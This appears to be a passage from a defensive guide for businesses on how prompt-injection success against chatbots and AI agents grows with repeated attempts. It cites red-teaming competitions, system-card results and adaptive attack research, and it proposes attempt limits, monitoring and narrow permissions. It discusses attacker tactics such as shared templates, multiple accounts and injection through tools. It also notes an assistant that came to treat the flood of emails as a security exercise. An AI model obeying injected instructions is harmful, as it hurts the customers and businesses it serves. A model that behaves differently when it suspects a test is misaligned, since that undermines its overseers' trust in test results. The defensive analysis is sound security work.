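| 0.1 percent | 3 percent | 38 percent | 63 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.3 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 86 percent |

The attempts can come from many different people. Suppose one in 1,000 of the retailer's 200,000 monthly conversations is a prank. That makes 2,400 pranks a year, and at a success rate of 0.1 percent, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one works. The retailer can therefore expect an embarrassing screenshot eventually, even if no customer tries more than three times.

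### One good idea in a hundred

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 100 ideas for getting an improper refund, of which one works half the time and the other 99 never work. The average success rate is 0.5 percent, so a thief would need about 200 attempts per refund under the formula. At four minutes each, he would earn less than 4 pounds an hour.

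No actual thief is in that position. A thief who finds the working idea needs about two tries, or eight minutes, to get 50 pounds, while one who keeps rewording one of the other 99 ideas can go on for a year and get nothing.

An unsafe chatbot is also more likely to pass its test when some attack ideas work much better than others. If each of the 900 attempts independently had the average 0.5 percent chance of success, all of them would fail only 1.1 percent of the time. But if the retailer's 30 ideas are a random selection from the 100, there is a 70 percent chance that they leave out the one that works, and then every attempt fails.

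Much of an attacker's skill lies in choosing the right idea, and once he shares the idea, others can use it without that skill. It took some insight to work out how to take over Instagram accounts through Meta's support tool, but other people then simply copied the method from a video.

### What public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran it with sponsors that included the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. The agents ran on 22 models and did 44 simulated jobs. In one, the attacker tried to get a medical assistant to open another patient's records. The organisers hid the models' names. An automated judge made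 the first decisions, and government experts ruled on appeals.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (3.4 percent) succeeded. The average participant made about 900 attempts, as many as in the retailer's whole plan, and succeeded about 31 times. Every model repeatedly broke its rules for every behaviour the organisers had targeted.

Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct attacks. These are rates per session, so they aren't comparable with the 3.4 percent rate per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference for a much newer model, which resisted attacks typed into the chat better than attacks arriving through tools and outside content. The two faults the retailer planted in the delivery note were therefore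 serious ones to miss.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With a single try, they got the models to break their rules on 20 to 60 percent of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the rate was close to 100 percent for most models. Anyone who obtained the collection could have copied the best competitors' attacks without having their skill. The organisers planned to keep it private, partly to prevent misuse.

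The models are now old, but a later competition had a similar overall result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a particular harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

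A few people and a few ideas accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. One template, in 63 nearly identical versions, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five most widely successful templates each came from a single person. Against Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, so the 0.5 percent attack success rate for that model averages those 13 with 24 where nothing worked.

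Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of attacks that worked. For several models, successes rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a strong idea and others reused it. A test of 900 attempts would have been too short to show that steeper rise.

These percentages are not forecasts for a business chatbot. The attacks were easier because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and because the organisers asked suppliers to switch off their filters. But each attack had only one turn, so the competition didn't measure what a patient attacker can do over a long conversation.

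The competition also shows the limits of testing with published prompts. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The organisers released only 95 attacks to the public, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Because these attacks were picked partly for their weakness, a chatbot that resists them may still be vulnerable to stronger ones.

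Gray Swan has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan's newest contest, a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injection against agents in production, was still under way when the report appeared.

### Results by number of attempts

Some developers now publish success rates for repeated attacks in a system card, which describes their tests of a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives the rates for one attempt and for 15 attempts, using attacks from Gray Swan's competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan test. The last column applies the repetition formula to the one-attempt rate.

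| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 percent | 63 percent after 100 | 99 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 percent | 20.0 percent after 15 | 38 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 percent | 5.5 percent after 15 | 7 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 percent | 2.0 percent after 15 | 3 percent |

Repeated tries helped the attacker against every model, though less than the formula predicts. Differences in difficulty between scenarios would produce this shortfall, because extra tries add nothing when a scenario resists every attack. Anthropic published the comparison with GPT-5.6 to show its own model's strength, so an independent repeat would be useful.

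In another test in the same card, the average success rate obscures a large difference between scenarios. Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios, and an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. Overall, 0.54 percent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All 15 or so successes came from one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5 percent and an attacker would need about 13 attempts. In each of the other 13 scenarios, the attacker failed all 200 times.

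Anthropic argues that real attackers have a harder time because they don't know the deployment they are attacking and each further attempt may give them away. Unfamiliarity is less of an obstacle with a public chatbot, since anyone can open the chat window and practise on the target itself. Repeated attempts against the retailer's chatbot risk detection only if someone is monitoring the chats.

How well a model resists attack can also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Added safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1 percent. A company that rents a model therefore needs results for a setting like its own, and many suppliers don't provide them. VentureBeat compared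 four developers in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how success rates rise with repeated attempts.

Opus 4.6 also withstood a large public test. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an AI assistant running on the model and try to make it reveal a secret. In three days, 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails, and none of them got the secret. Willison (2026) reported that by June, 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, still without a leak. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on their success rate would be 0.05 percent.

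The average sender, however, made only three attempts, about as many as a bored customer might make. Irarrázaval noticed that most attacks were single messages, and thinks somebody who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than somebody who sent 20 variations at once. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant also began to skip emails as likely injections, and around the 500th it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Some of the later attempts may therefore have tested very little.

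Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most with attack success rates above 90 percent. The original evaluations had reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

Adapting an attack used to require a patient expert, but programs can now do some of the work. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attacker that revises its approach after each failure. It achieved its goal in 63.2 percent of tasks against simulated agents for telecoms, office work, customer records and coding. The attacker had several attempts at each task and the agents were simulated, so this figure does not estimate the success rate against a live chatbot. Still, a fraudster who can rent such a tool can carry out more skilled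 attacks without learning how to adapt them.

### When a test for casual misuse is enough

A small business may reply that nobody will spend a month attacking its chatbot. Such persistent attackers probably do account for very few conversations, and many companies would waste money on a full-scale exercise to test their defences against an organised group.

How much skill and persistence testers need depends on what a successful attacker would get. If a chatbot answers only from public help pages, has no tools or customer records, and stops at a fixed monthly cost, a specialist who defeats it gets only off-topic text or public information. A few days of employees attacking it with published prompts and asking ordinary questions about the company's policies is enough testing. The main exception is a chatbot whose words alone could injure somebody, such as one for distressed patients, which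 needs testers who understand the patients more than it needs persistent attackers.

Connected tools make a casual test insufficient, because they give somebody a reason to persist.

| What the chatbot can do | Who has a reason to persist | Test in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from public pages, with a spending ceiling | Hardly anyone | A few days by employees |
| Look up orders or personal records | Fraudsters, or somebody looking for one particular customer | Direct tests of the identity check, and attacks through every entry point |
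| Pay refunds, give discounts or take payments | Fraudsters and organised groups | The same, plus direct tests of every limit and a hired firm's adaptive attacks |
| Send messages in the company's name | Fraudsters who want to deceive its customers | Attacks through documents and notes, with a check of what actually goes out |
| Reset passwords, change contact details or run code | Specialists and organised groups | Several weeks by specialists, and a review of the code that limits each action |

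The number of businesses using the same chatbot also matters. An attacker may not earn enough from one village shop's refund tool to justify a month's work, but many shops may rent the same chatbot from one vendor, and then what the attacker learns from one shop helps against the others. The vendor can more easily afford the specialist than any of the shops can.

### Limits, monitoring and small permissions

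A retailer can make persistence less useful by blocking an account after a set number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.33 percent chance of success and the block comes after 40 attempts, a person with one account has a 12 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With a dozen accounts, the chance rises to 80 percent, so the limit should also cover accounts that share a payment card or delivery address.

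Monitoring can do more than a fixed limit. Suppose each failed attempt has probability d of getting the attacker shut out for good. His chance of succeeding before that happens is:

> p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

An attacker who succeeds in 0.33 percent of attempts will eventually get through if nobody is watching. If staff catch only one failed attempt in 20, his chance of ever succeeding falls to 6 percent. It rises to 54 percent if he uses a dozen accounts that staff don't link to each other.

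Monitoring is much less effective against skilled attackers. An attacker who already knows a method that works half the time will succeed before he is caught in 95 percent of cases, because on average he fails only once first. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, welcomes the progress in blocking particular attacks but, like David C, doesn't expect anyone to prevent prompt injection completely. Willison advises against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, no matter how many attempts have failed.

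Restricting what a chatbot is allowed to do limits the damage from both skilful and persistent attackers. If the refund service allows one automatic refund per account each month, the fraudster with 12 accounts can take at most 600 pounds a month, however good the attack is. The group with 500 accounts could still take 25,000 pounds a month. But if honest refunds come to about 2,000 pounds a day and the service sends everything beyond 2,500 pounds to a member of staff, the group gets roughly 500 pounds before a person looks at the next request.

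A cap on the total doesn't protect a customer whose former partner wants her address, because he needs to succeed only once. The order tool shouldn't give the chatbot the address. He might still learn the delivery date, so the retailer should also require a login instead of an order number and a postcode he already knows.
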